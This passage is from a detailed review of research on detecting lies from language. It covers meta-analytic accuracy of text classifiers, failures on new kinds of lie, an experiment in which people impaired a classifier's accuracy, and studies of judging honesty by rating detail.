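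The choice of representation or model, by contrast, changes accuracy by only a few points. Embeddings are 1.5 points more accurate than word categories. Compared with traditional statistical methods, models such as BERT, a language model that researchers usually fine-tune for the task, are 3.5 points more accurate, and large language models are 1.2 points less accurate. Researchers mostly asked the large models for a verdict without fine-tuning them, so this result is weak evidence of how well they could do after fine-tuning. The literature search also ended with papers from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

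Testing on a different dataset lowers predicted accuracy by 4.7 points compared with cross-validation, but only 24% of the 6,136 classifiers were tested this way. The average loss is much smaller than the one Kleinberg and colleagues found using statements about weekend plans, probably because "a different dataset" can mean anything from more reviews of a similar kind to a completely new kind of lie.

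### Is there a ceiling?

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* puts the ceiling at 70% to 75%. Its main argument is that very different methods reach about the same accuracy. Experts who score statements by hand for signs of real memory are right about 70% of the time. Interview methods that make lying more demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Classifiers reach 74.4% on average, despite 25 years of progress in machine learning.

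I think "ceiling" is too strong a word, because all of these figures are averages, not upper limits. Many classifiers score well above 75%. Some of those results surely come from flawed datasets or lenient tests, but the pooled estimate doesn't show that all of them do.

Manual and automated methods also agree less than their accuracy figures suggest. According to the analysis Brennen and Magnussen cite, the 70% for manual scoring should be about 58%. The reviewers point out that researchers have often tested manual methods on the same statements they used to choose the scoring rule, which inflates accuracy, but they found this practice in only 0.5% of the automated classifiers. If the manual figures are too high and the automated ones are closer to correct, the match between them is partly a coincidence.

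The reviewers also compare their result with an earlier meta-analysis, which Valerie Hauch and colleagues published in 2015 under the title *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* Most of the studies in it used LIWC. It found an average difference between lies and truths of g = 0.26, where g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. The reviewers convert this into accuracy with the formula

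accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For g = 0.26 this gives 55.2%, barely better than people manage unaided.

It would be easy to read the rise from 55.2% to 74.4% as eleven years of progress, but the 2015 figure describes the strength of a single cue, such as the share of first-person pronouns. Most of the classifiers in the new review combine many cues. If cues are unrelated to one another, their squared effects add up, and about 25 cues with g = 0.26 would together reach 74%. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them. Still, combining weak cues could account for much of the difference without any improvement in the cues themselves. (The best single cues do better than average. How much of a statement somebody could check has g = 0.49, which corresponds to 59.7%.)

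Any limit on accuracy could come from language itself or from the way people do the research. The best evidence that it comes from language is that richer representations have hardly helped. If lies contained strong signals that word counts miss, such as contradictions or an implausible order of events, embeddings should have found some of them. Hartwig and Bond's estimate of 67.9% accuracy on new statements, using human-scored cues, also suggests that people's behaviour reveals only a limited amount about whether they are lying.

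Wrong labels, by contrast, would lower measured accuracy however good the classifier is. If a classifier would be right about 80% of statements with correct labels, but one label in ten is wrong at random, it will agree with only 74% of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Only 12.5% of the reports used labels that somebody could verify for each statement. The research is also narrow. 82% of reports used only English, and 64% studied complete fabrications, although real lies are often mostly true with one false detail.

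Better practice might not raise the average, though. Classifiers have been less accurate when labels are verifiable rather than assigned, and when they are tested on new datasets. Lies hidden in a mostly true account would presumably be harder to detect than complete fabrications. The reviewers hope that a model trained on a large multilingual collection of lies would exceed the current ceiling. Building one would at least be a fair test. If accuracy on new, verified statements stopped rising as the collection grew, there would be good reason to think that language itself limits accuracy. For now, 70% to 75% is better understood as the usual result of current methods on current datasets, and a classifier in a new setting could easily do worse.

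### Lies on a new topic

How much worse a classifier does depends on whether lying changes people's language in the same way across situations. Loconte and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Google's language model FLAN-T5 on three English datasets: 2,500 opinions on five topics such as abortion, 5,506 stories about personal experiences, and the 1,640 statements about planned activities that Kleinberg and Verschuere had collected.

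They trained and tested the model in three ways: within a single collection of statements, on a mix of all three collections, and by training on two collections and testing on the third. The model beat earlier results when its training included the kind of statement in the test, and the larger of its two versions did better. They report no such success when the test collection was left out of training. The 2026 meta-analysis cites this study among those in which accuracy can fall to chance on a new kind of lie, and gives the example of a model that detects false opinions but not false intentions.

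The average lengths of the statements help to explain why.

| Kind of statement | Words in truthful statements | Words in deceptive statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions | 66.7 | 51.4 |
| Personal experiences | 269.8 | 240.5 |
| Planned activities | 47.0 | 53.6 |

Lies are shorter than truths in the first two collections, which cover opinions and experiences, as the theory about mental effort predicts, but they are longer in the third, which covers plans. A model that learned from the first two that short statements tend to be lies would therefore be wrong more often than right if it applied that rule to plans. Other features also reverse. For example, concrete words are more common in deceptive opinions and in truthful statements about plans. A model trained on all three kinds of statement could learn a different rule for each without learning what lies have in common.

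The "lies" in the collection of personal experiences are stories that people made up after reading a summary of somebody else's experience, for a project on imagination, not deception. A model trained on this collection may partly learn to distinguish remembered stories from invented ones, whether or not the writer meant to mislead anyone.

Velutharambath and colleagues asked whether text alone reveals deception at all. They compared their three collections of arguments, in which a text counts as deceptive if its writer doesn't believe the claim, with four older English collections. Two of the older collections were the opinions and planned activities that Loconte and colleagues had used. For each collection, they trained several kinds of classifier and tested them on topics kept out of training.

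They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of statements labelled as lies that are lies with the share of lies caught. They averaged this with the same measure for truths, so guessing scores about 0.5. On the opinions, the classifiers that used word features and a fine-tuned language model all scored between 0.7 and 0.8, even on unfamiliar topics. What a classifier learns from opinions on one issue can therefore carry over to another, although each writer had given opinions on five topics, so some of the same people may have written both the training and the test statements. On the researchers' own collections, the scores were around 0.5 or lower.

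Velutharambath and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between deception and any of the individual word features they measured in the three new collections, in German or in English. The older collections had some significant correlations, but they were weak and often inconsistent. For example, a high score on LIWC's measure of authentic language went with truthful opinions but with deceptive plans. The researchers conclude that earlier classifiers probably succeeded by picking up peculiarities of particular datasets.

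However, Velutharambath and colleagues' own task may have made lies unusually hard to detect. Everyone was trying to write a persuasive argument, which may make liars and honest people write alike. In the two newer collections, the deceptive texts also came from people instructed to argue against something they believed, as a debater might. This resembles the artificial lying that two of the same researchers had criticised in 2024. The collections are also fairly small, with 804 to 1,031 texts each. The team accepts that higher-stakes lies might leave clearer traces, and limits its conclusion to low-stakes writing.

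The results still count against a general lie detector for text. A classifier can do well on the kind of statement it was trained on and fail on another, and the user may have no labelled examples from the new setting to check it against. Liars can also change their wording on purpose. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* that rewording by a language model can reduce both human and machine accuracy to chance.

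## People and a classifier rate the same 325 statements

The average scores for people and classifiers come from different statements, so some of the gap may exist because one set was easier to judge. Kleinberg and Verschuere avoided this problem by having people and a classifier judge the same 325 statements. They also showed some of the people the classifier's score and let them change it, to test whether people and the classifier do better together.

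There was some reason to hope so. A classifier can weigh dozens of word counts at once, but it can't judge whether a statement is plausible. Kleinberg and Verschuere imagine a traveller who says they will take the Tube into London from Stansted Airport. A reader who knows that the Tube doesn't run to Stansted would be suspicious, but counting kinds of words wouldn't reveal the error.

C. G. Harris had tried combining human and machine judgement on hotel reviews in 2019. The best classifier alone was right 94.9% of the time, which left hardly any room for improvement, and judges who saw a classifier's verdict were right 95.1% of the time. Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect that the reviews were easy to classify because only the genuine reviewers had seen the hotel. Harris's judges also couldn't tell how sure the classifier was, and could only answer "fake" or "not fake".

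The published version of the new experiment, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), has the same main figures as the preprint: 1,640 statements, 69% accuracy for the classifier alone, and chance-level accuracy once people could overrule it. The detailed figures below are from the preprint.

### The statements and the classifier

The final collection includes 1,640 of the 2,027 people who wrote about a plan for the coming week. Most of the others had missing or very short answers. Everyone was asked to describe the activity as specifically as possible and, in a second question, to say what information would reassure the researchers that they were telling the truth. They knew that human experts would read their answers and an automated system would assess them. On average, they rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.45 out of 10.

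The liars claimed another participant's real plan as their own, so their stories were rarely far-fetched. Loconte and colleagues, who later reused the collection, give an example of two people writing about going swimming with a daughter. The lie is plausible and as specific as the truth. The honest writer takes a 16-month-old to a weekly class where she learns to blow bubbles and use floats. The liar describes taking an eight-year-old early on Saturday, when the pool is quiet and she is already up watching cartoons, so that she can practise in the deep end before starting a new school.

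The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a statement's features, such as whether more than a certain percentage of the words are pronouns. The trees differ because each one is trained on a different random sample of the training statements and uses random subsets of the features. The class probability is roughly the share of trees that classify the statement as deceptive.

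Kleinberg and Verschuere trained one random forest on 93 LIWC measures and another on the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They trained both on 1,313 statements and tested them on the remaining 327. The LIWC version did better, so judges saw its scores.

### Three groups of judges

The researchers recruited 586 judges and gave each five statements. They left out two of the 327 test statements to make the numbers divide evenly. Judges read only the answer to the first question. They earned £1.25 for taking part plus 25p for each correct judgement, so a perfect score doubled their pay.

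About 35% of the judges worked without the classifier, on a slider that started at 50. For another 30%, the slider started at the classifier's score, and they could move it anywhere. They learned that the score came from an artificial intelligence program trained on some of the statements. The remaining 34% also started from the classifier's score but could move the slider only 10 points in either direction.

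The instructions didn't mention how accurate the program was or why it gave a particular score. They told judges to "adjust the AI judgment", which may have encouraged some people to move the slider even when they had no reason to.

The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The human figures are based on the average of about three ratings per statement, not on individual ratings.

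| Who judged | Accuracy | AUC | Lie detection rate | Truth detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 50% (45–56) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% (45–58) | 0.49 (0.43–0.55) | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% (62–72) | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) | 60% | 74% |
| Classifier using LIWC | 69% (63–74) | 0.75 (0.69–0.80) | 76% | 60% |
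| Classifier using parts of speech | 64% (58–69) | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 71% | 56% |

About 52% of the statements in the collection are lies, so always answering "lie" would be right about that often. The LIWC classifier clearly beat that rate, and the unaided judges did not. The classifier's 69% accuracy is a little below the pooled average of 74.4% in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. The judges' AUC of 0.52 is lower than the 0.57 implied by Bond and DePaulo's data, but the confidence interval includes 0.57, so these judges may have been no worse than usual.

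(The 51% for people who could overrule the classifier is probably a slip. Elsewhere the preprint counts 152 correct verdicts out of 310 for this group, or 49%, which is also what the two detection rates imply. Both figures are at chance level.)

The judges with a 10-point limit look much better because most of their accuracy came from the classifier. They moved its scores by an average of only 1.6 points towards "truthful", which barely changed the AUC. Their verdicts corrected 23 of the classifier's errors but introduced 28 new ones.

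Even some of those changes may have come from a difference in thresholds rather than from the judges. The classifier's verdict switches from "truth" to "lie" at 50, but Kleinberg and Verschuere used a threshold of 52 for the human ratings, so a statement that the classifier scored at 51 became a "truth" if the judges did not change the score. More than half of the classifier's scores were between 40 and 60, so a small difference like this affects quite a few verdicts. It helps to explain why the lie detection rate fell from 76% to 60% while the truth detection rate rose from 60% to 74%.

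### What truth bias can and can't explain

Kleinberg and Verschuere think that truth bias could explain why people made the classifier's results worse. The bias is certainly there. People working alone judged about 77% of the statements truthful, although only about 48% were. (Averaging probably exaggerates this. If most judges lean towards "truthful", the average of three ratings will be on that side more often than a single rating.)

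But truth bias can't explain why people working alone did no better than chance. If their ratings of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.52 means even the best threshold would classify only about 51% of an even mix correctly. At the top of the confidence interval, an AUC of 0.58, it would classify 56% correctly. The average rating was 38.8 for lies and 37.1 for truths, a gap of less than two points, while ratings typically varied by about 20 points between statements. A lower threshold would have caught more liars, but it would have accused honest people at nearly the same rate.

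The judges who could overrule the classifier started from scores with an AUC of 0.75 and finished with an AUC of 0.49. They must have moved lies further towards "truthful" than truths, or changed the scores so erratically that the ranking was lost, because shifting every score equally would have left the AUC at 0.75.

On average, people moved lies 20.8 points towards "truthful" and truths 11.0 points, but the size of the move varied widely between statements, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The extra 9.8 points for lies removed nearly all of the classifier's advantage. The classifier's scores were bunched around the middle of the scale, which, together with its AUC of 0.75, suggests that the average lie started only 10 or 11 points above the average truth.

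Kleinberg and Verschuere conclude that truth bias was almost twice as strong for lies as for truths when judges had full control. A simpler explanation than special leniency towards liars is that the judges paid almost no attention to where the slider started. Suppose a judge would have rated every statement 37 anyway. If the classifier put a lie at 58 and a truth at 47, the judge moves the lie 21 points and the truth 10. The moves differ because the starting points differ, even though the judge treats both statements the same way.

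Other results support this explanation. Judges who saw the classifier's score had nearly the same detection rates as those who did not. They agreed with the classifier's verdicts 46.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the other judges. If people's verdicts were unrelated to the classifier's, the two would agree about 45% of the time, because the classifier called about 59% of statements lies and people called fewer than a quarter of them lies.

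Truth bias explains why people missed far more lies than truths, as truth-default theory predicts. Accuracy fell because people replaced a moderately good score with their own judgement, which contained almost no information about who was lying.

It isn't clear why the judges ignored the classifier. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that people may not have trusted it, and that explaining its decisions might help. They also gave the judges no evidence that the classifier worked well, but Loconte and colleagues did in a later experiment.

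### Who is right when they disagree

People might still help if they were good at spotting the classifier's mistakes. The judges who worked alone provide the best test, because the classifier couldn't have influenced them. The table compares their verdicts with the classifier's on 323 statements.

| | People right | People wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier right | 107 | 116 |
| Classifier wrong | 55 | 45 |

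The judges and the classifier disagreed about 171 statements, and the classifier was right about 116 of these (68%). They agreed about 152, and were right about 107 of these (70%). The classifier's accuracy was therefore almost the same whether or not the judges agreed with it, so their verdicts added almost no information to the classifier's.

People were right about 55% of the statements that the classifier got wrong, but only 48% of those it got right. They may have noticed things it missed, such as an impossible Tube journey. But with so few statements, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

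The opposite biases of people and the classifier are also enough to produce this result. About 60 of the classifier's 100 mistakes were truthful statements that it called lies. People called most statements truthful, so they were bound to be right about many of these. They correctly identified 24% of lies and 78% of truthful statements. If those rates were the same whether or not the classifier was right, people would correctly judge about 56% of the statements it got wrong and 47% of those it got right, which is almost exactly what happened.

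Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the classifier would have been right about 278 of the 323 statements, or 86%, compared with 69% for the classifier alone. This gain is little evidence of the people's ability, because replacing their judgements with coin tosses would correct about half of the classifier's mistakes and still give about 85%.

### Cases where the classifier was unsure

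A more practical plan is to use the classifier for the clear cases and people for the rest. Kleinberg and Verschuere therefore analysed statements with a class probability near 0.5 separately. The table shows each method's accuracy on these statements, with class probability given as a percentage.

| Classifier's score | Statements | Classifier | People alone | People free to overrule | People limited to 10 points |
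| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 to 52 | 27 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| 45 to 55 | 101 | 56% | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| 40 to 60 | 180 | 62% | 53% | 55% | 59% |

The only encouraging result is the 60% in the top row, but its confidence interval runs from 39% to 79%. With more statements, the advantage disappears. In both wider ranges, the classifier did better than any group of people, even though these statements were hard for it to classify.

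The classifier's scores were a useful guide to its accuracy. It was right about 62% of the 180 statements it scored between 40 and 60, and its overall accuracy implies that it was right about 77% of the others. Identifying difficult statements is useful only if someone else can judge them more accurately, and people working alone did not. If they had decided those 180 statements and the classifier the rest, overall accuracy would have fallen from 69% to about 64%.

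### When one person in a hundred is lying

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 airport travellers are lying about their plans and that all detection rates stay the same as in the experiment.

| Who judges | Liars accused | Honest travellers accused | Correct accusations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 24 | 2,178 | 1.1% |
| People free to overrule | 25 | 2,376 | 1.0% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60 | 2,574 | 2.3% |
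| Classifier using LIWC | 76 | 3,960 | 1.9% |

If travellers were flagged as liars at random, 1% of those flagged would be lying. People judging without the classifier, or able to overrule it, hardly improve on this. The classifier alone almost doubles the rate, but 98% of the travellers it flags are honest, and it flags two in every five travellers.

People with a 10-point limit have the highest share of correct accusations because they accuse fewer people, which the classifier could also do with a higher threshold. They are not better at telling lies from truths, as their AUC is slightly lower than the classifier's.

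A very high threshold would help more, up to a point. If the classifier's scores for liars and for honest travellers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only 1% of honest travellers would catch about 8 or 9 of the 100 liars and miss the rest. It would also flag 99 honest people, so about 8% of the people flagged would be lying. That might be enough to justify asking someone a few more questions, but not refusing them entry.

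### Was the comparison fair?

Before the test, the classifier was trained on 1,313 statements from the same task, each labelled with the correct answer, while the judges had seen none. Their two practice trials only taught them how to move the slider, and five statements would have given them little chance to learn even if someone had told them the answers.

The lies in this collection were longer than the truths on average. A classifier can learn this from labelled examples, but a judge who expected lies to be shorter would make the wrong prediction.

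In experiments by Loconte and colleagues, a language model correctly classified 71% to 72% of the statements about plans when its training included others of the same kind, but only 55% to 56% when it did not. The lower accuracy is within the confidence interval for the unaided judges, and not far above the 52% for always answering "lie". Most of the program's advantage over people therefore seems to depend on having labelled examples of the same kind of statement.

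*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises three ways the psychologist Chaz Firestone has proposed to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Firestone also distinguishes performance, the score on a particular test, from competence, the underlying ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that how researchers present a task to people and machines can produce a difference in performance without a matching difference in competence.

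Testing a program on an unfamiliar kind of lie is one way to follow Firestone's advice. Another is to give the judges examples. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), some people studied selected examples before judging hotel reviews, some read guidelines, and some did both. One guideline was that fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives, such as "cleanest" and "worst".

Kleinberg and Verschuere gave their judges no such advice because research on lies about future plans had not yet established which signs to look for. They also accept that judges may have had few opportunities to use their general knowledge. Each statement described a different plan, and a judge usually couldn't know whether the details were odd for the person describing it. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with an activity that every judge knows well.

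How much this unfairness matters depends on the question. An airport with thousands of labelled statements could reasonably train a classifier on them, and would want to know whether it beats an untrained person. For that purpose, it is fair to count the classifier's advantage from training. But the experiment doesn't show that a program is better than a person at judging a kind of lie that neither has seen before.

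### Experts and novices read interview transcripts

Untrained members of the public may also be the wrong people to compare with a classifier. In *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025) tested novices, experts and classifiers on the same 62 interview transcripts. In each interview, an Italian volunteer talked freely about a holiday for about two minutes, then answered unexpected questions, such as whether anything had forced a change of plan. Thirty-two volunteers described a real holiday and 30 invented one.

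The 120 novices and 36 experts each read five or six transcripts and rated them from 1 (totally fabricated) to 10 (totally genuine). "Expert" is a loose term here. Nineteen of the experts were psychology students and 17 were practitioners such as psychologists and lawyers, and only about 14% of the whole group worked in forensic psychology at the time.

The experts received training in reality monitoring, a method of scoring statements for the kinds of detail expected in real memories. They watched a video lesson with two worked examples. For each transcript, they scored eight features from 1 to 7, including vividness, realism and information about time. They added seven of the scores and subtracted the eighth, which measured references to the speaker's own thinking, before giving their overall rating.

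| Who judged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Novices | 54.7% |
| Experts | 59.4% |
| Best classifier using the experts' scores | 57.9% |
| Best classifier using automated reality-monitoring scores | 57.1% |
| Best classifier that also used length and complexity | 69.4% |
| Best classifier using features selected from the data | 77.3% |

The abstract gives 54.7% for novices, but the results section gives 54.1%. Always answering "genuine" would be right 51.6% of the time. Neither group did significantly better than that, and the experts were not significantly better than the novices.

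Loconte and colleagues then tried to find out why the experts had done badly. One possibility was that they had noticed useful things in the transcripts but combined them poorly. If so, a classifier trained on their scores should have been able to combine them better, but its accuracy was about the same as theirs. A classifier that used automated measures of the same features was no better. The researchers conclude that reality monitoring was not very informative for these interviews. (With only 62 transcripts to learn from, though, a classifier could easily miss a weak pattern.)

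Adding measures of length, readability and vocabulary raised the classifiers' best accuracy to 69.4%. This result came from the free account of the holiday, although the researchers had expected better results from the answers to unexpected questions, which were supposed to be harder for liars. The researchers reached the 77.3% accuracy by extracting 128 features from the full text and using the data to select the 20 most informative.

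Both of these figures are probably too high. Each is the best of 12 results, from four types of classifier on three versions of the text (the free account, the answers to unexpected questions, and both together). The 12 results average about 62% for the theory-based features and 67% for the features selected from the data. The researchers also appear to have selected the 20 features using all 62 transcripts before cross-validation. If so, the labels of the test transcripts influenced which features the classifier used.

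The reported statistical tests make the classifiers' lead over people look more certain than it is. They treat each classifier's 30 rounds of cross-validation as separate observations, although all 30 used the same 62 transcripts. By a rough calculation based on 62 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the classifier with 69.4% accuracy is about 58% to 81%, which includes the experts' 59.4%.

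## Rating detail instead of honesty

The experts who read the holiday interviews scored eight features of each transcript before giving a verdict, and they did little better than novices. Verschuere and colleagues instead asked people to rate only how detailed a statement was and to ignore everything else. They call this the use-the-best heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that leaves out most of the available information, and such rules can work surprisingly well. In one study their paper cites, age and criminal record alone predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm that used 137 criteria.

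They chose detail because real memories should contain more of it than invented accounts, and because most other cues are far weaker. An earlier meta-analysis of 88 cues found a median effect size (d) of 0.10.

### The campus alibis

Studies 1 to 3 used 64 handwritten alibis in Dutch, half of them from students who had just staged the theft of an exam. Each judge read 16 alibis, eight of which were lies. A control group answered the question "How truthful is this statement?" on a slider from −100 to +100, using any cue they liked.

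In Study 1, the other group rated how verifiable each alibi was, on a slider of the same length. An activity counted as verifiable if a camera had recorded it, if it had left a trace such as a card payment, or if an identifiable witness was there. This group's instructions didn't mention lying.

Studies 2 and 3 used online participants instead of students and added a third group, who rated detail. The definition of detail covered descriptions of people, places, actions, objects and events, and how far the statement seemed "complete, concrete, striking or rich in details".

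In these two studies combined, people rating honesty gave truths an average of 27 and lies 25. People rating detail gave truths 37 and lies 15, and people rating verifiability gave truths 39 and lies 17. For six of the nine studies, the table shows the difference between truths and lies as Cohen's d. As before, the studies' d measures how consistently judges tell the two apart.

| Study | Judges | Statements | Rating one cue | Comparison group |
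| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39 | Dutch alibis | verifiability 0.89 | honesty 0.10 |
| 2 | 108 | Dutch alibis | verifiability 0.81; detail 1.06 | honesty 0.39 |
| 3 | 230 | Dutch alibis | verifiability 1.23; detail 1.15 | honesty −0.10 |
| 4 | 192 | German transcripts | detail 0.75 | honesty 0.01 |
| 5 | 150 | Dutch alibis | detail 0.97 (told the purpose) | detail 1.02 (not told) |
| 7 | 171 | videos | detail 1.73 | looking away 0.21 |

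Study 2 did not show the predicted interaction: the gap between truths and lies was not significantly larger for people rating one cue than for people rating honesty. The single-cue groups did well, but the honesty group did better than expected. Verschuere and colleagues attributed this to chance because that group had only 30 people. They repeated the experiment with about twice as many participants and then merged the two datasets, which they had not planned to do. Study 3 showed the interaction clearly on its own, so the main result doesn't depend on the merged data.

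### Turning a detail rating into a verdict

To classify alibis as true or false from the detail ratings, Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings for each alibi and counted any alibi below a cut-off as a lie. They found the cut-off that gave the highest sum of the lie detection rate and the truth detection rate in Study 3 and applied it to the ratings from Study 2, then did the same in reverse.

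| Judges rated | AUC in Study 2 | AUC in Study 3 | Accuracy with the other study's cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.53 | 50% and 52% |
| Verifiability | 0.72 | 0.75 | 69% and 70% |
| Detail | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65% and 67% |

The middle of the slider, 0, would have been a poor cut-off because even lies had an average detail rating above it, so many would have passed as truthful. The midpoint between the average ratings for truths and lies is about 26.

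Both studies used the same 64 alibis, so this test shows that a cut-off carries over to new judges but doesn't show whether it would work for new statements. The accuracy figures are also based on averages of roughly 10 to 22 single-cue ratings per alibi, and one person's rating would be less reliable.

A group of untrained people making these quick ratings did about as well as trained coders who went through the alibis word by word, which is impressive for so little work. The untrained judges' ratings separated truths from lies with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.75. The coders' counts had a d of 0.69 for verifiable details and 0.77 for detail in general, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.71 if the counts follow bell curves of equal width. Verschuere and colleagues say the quick ratings did better, with a d of more than 1. But the two kinds of d aren't comparable, because the judges' d measures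 consistency across judges and the coders' d compares individual statements.

### Other statements and live interviews

Study 4 tested whether the result depended on the alibis. The judges, all fluent in German, read transcripts of students describing a search for someone called Michelle at a bus stop. Truth-tellers had gone to look for her, while liars only claimed they had. Judging a transcript took about a minute. Detail ratings again separated truths from lies, though less well than for the alibis, and honesty ratings did not separate them at all.

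So far, the people rating detail hadn't known that anyone was lying. If they had, they might have gone back to their usual ideas about liars. In Study 5 the researchers told half of the judges that some of the alibis were lies and that the goal was to find them. Afterwards, 74% of this group mentioned deception when asked about the purpose of the study, compared with 3% of the others, so most had taken it in. Their detail ratings were about as good. (The study had no group rating honesty, so it doesn't show how much either group gained.)

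In Study 6, four interviewers questioned 44 students about the previous half hour. Twenty-three had been looking for a place to study, and the other 21 had stolen an exam and pretended to have been looking for a place to study. The students had ten minutes to prepare and knew that a convincing account would earn them extra course credit. Straight after each interview, the interviewer rated the account's detail from 0 to 10, and an account that scored 6 or more counted as truthful.

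This rule correctly identified 91% of truths and 67% of lies, or 79% overall. The ratings had an AUC of 0.91, according to the supplement by Verschuere and colleagues. This is their best result but also one of the least secure. With 44 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 65% to 89%, and nobody made unguided judgements for comparison. The interviewers were also students on a research team trained in coding detail, so they weren't typical members of the public.

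Study 7 used 12 of the interview videos to test whether focusing on any single cue would help, simply by making people concentrate. Some judges rated detail and others rated how much the speaker looked away. The gaze ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with stopwatch measurements. But truth-tellers and liars looked away for about the same share of the time (60% and 62%), so even accurate gaze ratings were almost useless for finding lies.

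### Why one cue might beat four

In the published *Peer Review Information* (2023), two of the journal's referees criticised the comparison groups. One objected that people rating honesty might not know any useful cues, so outperforming them doesn't show that using one cue is better than using several. The other pointed out that the two groups answered different questions, and that rating detail is more like labelling statements than detecting lies. Verschuere and colleagues added Studies 8 and 9 in response.

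In Studies 8 and 9, every judge read 12 interview transcripts from Study 6 and had to call each one true or false. One group first rated detail alone. The other first rated detail and three more cues, which in Study 8 were emotion, unexpected complications and admitting to having forgotten something. In Study 9, spontaneous corrections replaced forgetting. The single-cue group was right 58.9% of the time in Study 8, compared with 54.3% for the four-cue group. In Study 9, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

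It seems odd that extra information should make people worse. One possible reason is that weak cues add noise. If cues are unrelated and a judge simply adds up k of them with equal weight, the total separates truths from lies by

d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / √k

For the interviews in Study 8, coders' scores had a d of 0.68 for emotion, 0.16 for complications and 0 for forgetting. The coders gave no directly comparable score for detail, but the number of verifiable details had a d of 1.09. Adding the four cues together gives a combined d of (1.09 + 0.68 + 0.16 + 0) / √4, or 0.97, which is lower than the 1.09 for detail alone. On an even mix of truths and lies, accuracy would be about 69% with all four cues and 71% with only detail.

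With the best possible weights, the four cues would give a d of 1.29 and an accuracy of about 74%. The extra cues contain some information, but a judge can use it only by knowing how much weight to give each cue. A classifier learns this from labelled statements, which these judges did not have. The advice in Study 8 was even misleading, because the four-cue group was told that truth-tellers admit to forgetting things more often, but those judges saw more such admissions in the lies. The evidence for complications may be unreliable too. Neequaye (2025), in *Reproducibility in lie detection research*, uses that cue as a case study of how flexible coding of statements can lead to false positives.

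But noise from weak cues would account for only about two points in this example, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. In Study 9, the four-cue judges' detail ratings separated truths from lies almost as well (d = 1.21) as those of people who rated only detail (d = 1.25). The four-cue judges had the useful information but lost much of it when they reached a verdict. Verschuere and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated 11 cues and correctly gave truths higher scores for detail, but their verdicts were no better than chance.

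The question judges are asked may also matter, because they can see how detailed a statement is but have to infer whether it is honest, and people disagree about how the two are related. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* found that 35% of participants thought liars give less detail, 37% thought they give more, and 27% saw no difference. This disagreement may explain why the judges who rated honesty in Studies 2 and 3 did no better than chance, even though 37% of them named detail as the cue they relied on most. Some of them may have taken detail as a sign of lying.

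The researchers therefore did more than tell judges to concentrate. They told them to measure detail, already knowing whether more detail suggested honesty or lying, and in some studies they also supplied the cut-off.

### A replication separates the cue from the cut-off

Study 9 gave the single-cue group a fixed rule, to call a statement true if its detail rating was six or more, but let the four-cue group turn their ratings into a verdict however they liked. Neither group had a fixed rule in Study 8, so some of the larger advantage in Study 9 could come from the rule rather than from using fewer cues.

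In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the comparison with 549 new participants and included both versions of the single-cue task.

| Experiment | Detail, no fixed cut-off | Detail, fixed cut-off | Four cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 8 | 58.9% | not tested | 54.3% |
| Study 9 | not tested | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

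They conclude that Study 9 replicated and Study 8 did not. Without the fixed cut-off, people who rated only detail did slightly worse than people who rated four cues. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 17 to 1 against any benefit.

Even in the successful replication, the advantage over four cues fell from 7.3 points to 2.8, and d fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The Bayes factor was only 1.23 to 1 in favour of a benefit, which is hardly any evidence. In the original Study 9 it was nearly 8,000 to 1. Verschuere and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

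In the new data, using a fixed cut-off added 4.6 points for people rating detail, which is more than the whole advantage of rating detail over rating four cues. No group rated four cues and then applied a fixed formula to them. Until someone tests such a group, the advice to use one cue is less secure than the advice not to leave the final step to the judge's intuition.

Zickfeld and Elbæk tested a different comparison, so none of this counts against the earlier finding that people rating detail did better than people rating honesty. Verschuere and colleagues predict that their rule may beat AI on new statements, but accuracy in their studies ranged from 59% to 79%, which includes values both below and above the pooled average of 74.4% for text classifiers. The two sets of figures also come from different material.

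### Liars who look you in the eye

Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, made the comparison that the first referee reports had found missing, with everyone giving a verdict and one group free to use any cue. The other group rated detail and applied the cut-off of six. (Lob and colleagues describe that number as an informed guess that splits the scale in half. On the longer slider from Studies 2 and 3, the halfway point of 26 corresponds to 6.3, so it was a good guess.)

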